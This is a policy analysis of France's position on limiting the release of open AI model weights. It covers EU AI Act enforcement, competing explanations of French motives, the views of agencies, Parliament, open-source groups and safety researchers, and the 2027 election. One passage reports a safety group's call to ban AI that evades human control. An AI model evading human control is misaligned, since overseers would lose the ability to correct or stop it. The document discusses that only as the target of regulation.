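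France could not protect Mistral from a European limit either. The Commission can already ask a company to restrict a model without a vote by EU governments. If Mistral refused after a year with €1 billion in revenue, the Commission could fine it up to €30 million. The Commission can also change the computing threshold unless the Parliament or a large majority of governments objects.

A new rule about releasing weights would require amending the AI Act, and France could be outvoted. Germany, whose support France needed in 2023, signed the September call for mandatory tests. Without Germany, France and Italy would need at least two more governments to block a law, such as Poland and one other. France would be in a stronger position at the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, but the United States and China could make an agreement without consulting anyone else.

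### Three explanations of French policy

People explain France's support for open models as a way to protect French companies, as a way to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers, or as a belief in openness for its own sake. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about events that could plausibly happen in the next few years.

| If France mainly wants to... | A serious incident involves an open model | The United States and China agree on limits | Mistral closes its best models |
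|---|---|---|---|
| protect its firms | It backs limits that spare Mistral, especially if the model was Chinese | It asks for room to catch up before joining | It loses interest in defending open weights |
| avoid dependence | It accepts limits on public release if French institutions can keep copies | It demands a seat and guaranteed access, or refuses | It accepts this, but wants a veto over any sale |
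| defend openness as such | It defends publication and pays for better defences | It objects, and keeps supporting open releases | It criticises Mistral and funds open alternatives |

The incident would be the least informative of these events, because the government would be under pressure to act whatever it believed. CFG compares open weights to nuclear power, where accidents changed public acceptance and regulation for decades. Even a French minister who favoured open models might agree to a threshold after an attack on a hospital, to prevent something worse. The government's position on the details would reveal more about its motives. It would argue about where the threshold falls if it were protecting Mistral, and about who may keep copies if it were worried about dependence.

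France's reaction to an agreement between the US and China would better show whether it cares more about protecting Mistral or about avoiding dependence on other countries. If the agreement stopped China from publishing strong models, Mistral would lose its main open competitors, so a government protecting Mistral should welcome it. A government worried about dependence would object that two countries were deciding which AI everyone else could have. France could voice both reactions.

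Part of the third event has already happened. Mistral restricted the licence of Large 4, and the state tested a proprietary Mistral model for its employees although permissively licensed ones existed. Ministers didn't object, which is some evidence against the view that France believes in openness as such. But Mistral still publishes Large 4's weights, so a better test would be how ministers respond to a flagship model that nobody can download.

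Mensch's account of why Mistral publishes weights fits the first two explanations better. He told the deputies that giving models away was a way to decentralise the market and displace established companies. That is a good reason for a newcomer, but it gets weaker as the company becomes established.

### The security agencies and Parliament

The security agencies' position is hard to predict because they have reasons to want both open models and limits on them. French defenders need a capable model that they can run on their own machines without sending sensitive code abroad, but they would prefer that attackers didn't have it. A threshold above which only approved institutions could get copies would suit the agencies well, although they haven't publicly asked for one. They may also know less about the most capable models than they would like. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, said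 at Mensch's hearing that Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, hadn't tried Mythos himself.

Parliament has been more interested in who owns and buys technology. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), calls free software the only real alternative to the model of the American giants. Its rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, wants free software to be central to French digital strategy. In her summary, *Tout comprendre NUMERIQUE*, she also warns that companies whose products have become critical to the state could be sold. A report by the Sénat (2026) recommends using public procurement to consolidate the French AI industry.

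Chatelain's argument works well for office software, where users benefit when anyone can inspect and repair the code. It is weaker for a model that can plan an attack, because repairing the model doesn't fix the attacker's copy. A duty to buy open source would also increase pressure on Mistral to publish its best models, while other governments might want it to withhold some of them.

### Open-source groups and safety researchers

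Étienne Gonnu of April, a French association that promotes free software, told the inquiry that users' freedoms to study, modify and share software serve the general interest. A public body that gives up one of these freedoms should therefore have to justify the choice by an interest of equal value, in proportion to what it gives up. That leaves some room for safety, which is surely such an interest. Free-software principles also concern what users may do with a program once they have it, and don't oblige a developer to publish one. But free-software groups would probably fight a state ban on publication.

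In July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Microsoft and SpaceX, to persuade regulators that cyber defence depends on open models. Begeek's *Nvidia pousse les gouvernements à protéger l’IA ouverte* (2026) reports that the alliance uses the Hugging Face break-in as its example. Nvidia has an interest here, since everyone who runs a large model needs chips, but the example is a good one that French officials could have chosen themselves.

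CeSIA wants binding rules. On 9 July it and six other European organisations wrote to the president of the Commission, together with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the MEP Brando Benifei, to ask her to enforce the AI Act diligently. It also campaigns for worldwide bans on autonomous cyberweapons, on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction and on AI that evades human control. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* objects that the Commission's plans to simplify the law would leave AI providers to judge themselves.

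CeSIA also analysed 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI. It found that 73% mentioned safety, and that binding measures were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. People who write to the UN about AI aren't typical of the public, but the result still makes it harder for French ministers to claim that all of industry opposes rules.

### The 2027 election

Macron can't stand for a third consecutive term in April 2027. None of the main contenders is known for a position on publishing the weights of dangerous models, so their parties and past decisions are the best guide.

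Édouard Philippe, who commissioned the Villani report as prime minister and announced his candidacy in 2024, would probably continue Macron's support for French companies. The National Rally, the far-right party of Marine Le Pen and Jordan Bardella, attached its own contribution to the inquiry's report. It generally wants less power for Brussels, so it would probably resist limits enforced by the Commission but might like ones controlled by Paris. On the left, Sophia Chikirou of Jean-Luc Mélenchon's France Unbowed asked in 2025 why France didn't block DeepSeek, which suggests that her party doesn't welcome every open model. The Greens are the most committed to open source, judging by Chatelain's report.

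These are guesses based on little evidence, but the next president will probably face the question early. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). That deadline falls about seven months after the election.

### Why France might refuse any limit on release

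A limit would hurt France immediately, while its benefit would depend on what other countries did. If Mistral withheld a model and a Chinese company published an equal one a month later, the limit would have delayed attackers by a month, at the expense of Mistral's hold on its customers' attention. French defenders would again have to run Chinese models or ask Washington for access to American ones, which it withdrew overnight in June, and no French president would want to explain that to voters.

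A minister could add that weights are only one part of an attack, and that the better response is to protect hospitals and power stations. CFG agrees that some misuse is unavoidable and that societies have to prepare for it. The minister's argument would be more convincing if France were well prepared. Latombe wrote in July that the Commission might take France to court before the end of the year because Parliament hadn't passed an overdue cybersecurity law.

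The government could also distrust whoever sets the threshold. American companies with closed models would benefit from a low one. Once an official body can forbid publication, it may extend the ban to models that are merely inconvenient. These are reasonable worries, but they are reasons to keep the rule narrow, make its criteria public and allow appeals.

### Why France might accept one

French leaders already treat the most capable models as strategic weapons. In June the economy minister endorsed a comparison with de Gaulle's nuclear bomb. De Gaulle built the bomb for independence and kept its design secret. A president who took that comparison seriously would want France to have a model like Mythos and very few others to have it.

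A limit would also fit France's wish for access to its allies' best models, since Washington has little reason to share them with a country whose companies might publish equivalents. Mensch has told deputies that a company has no legitimacy to set the ethical limits on its technology by itself, and should work within a framework that has democratic legitimacy. He was talking about the army's use of AI, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the decision to publish a dangerous model.

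The case for refusal depends mainly on Chinese laboratories publishing their models, and China's policy may be changing. CeSIA reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to its most advanced models, and LeMagIT's *Contrôle à l’export* describes uncertainty about whether Chinese export controls will cover open frontier models. If Chinese laboratories keep publishing, France will probably refuse a threshold for weights, with a decent argument for doing so. If they stop, Mistral could become the main source of frontier models that anyone can download. French ministers would then find it much harder to argue that attackers can get similar models elsewhere, and the government could agree to a threshold without losing the market to a Chinese competitor.
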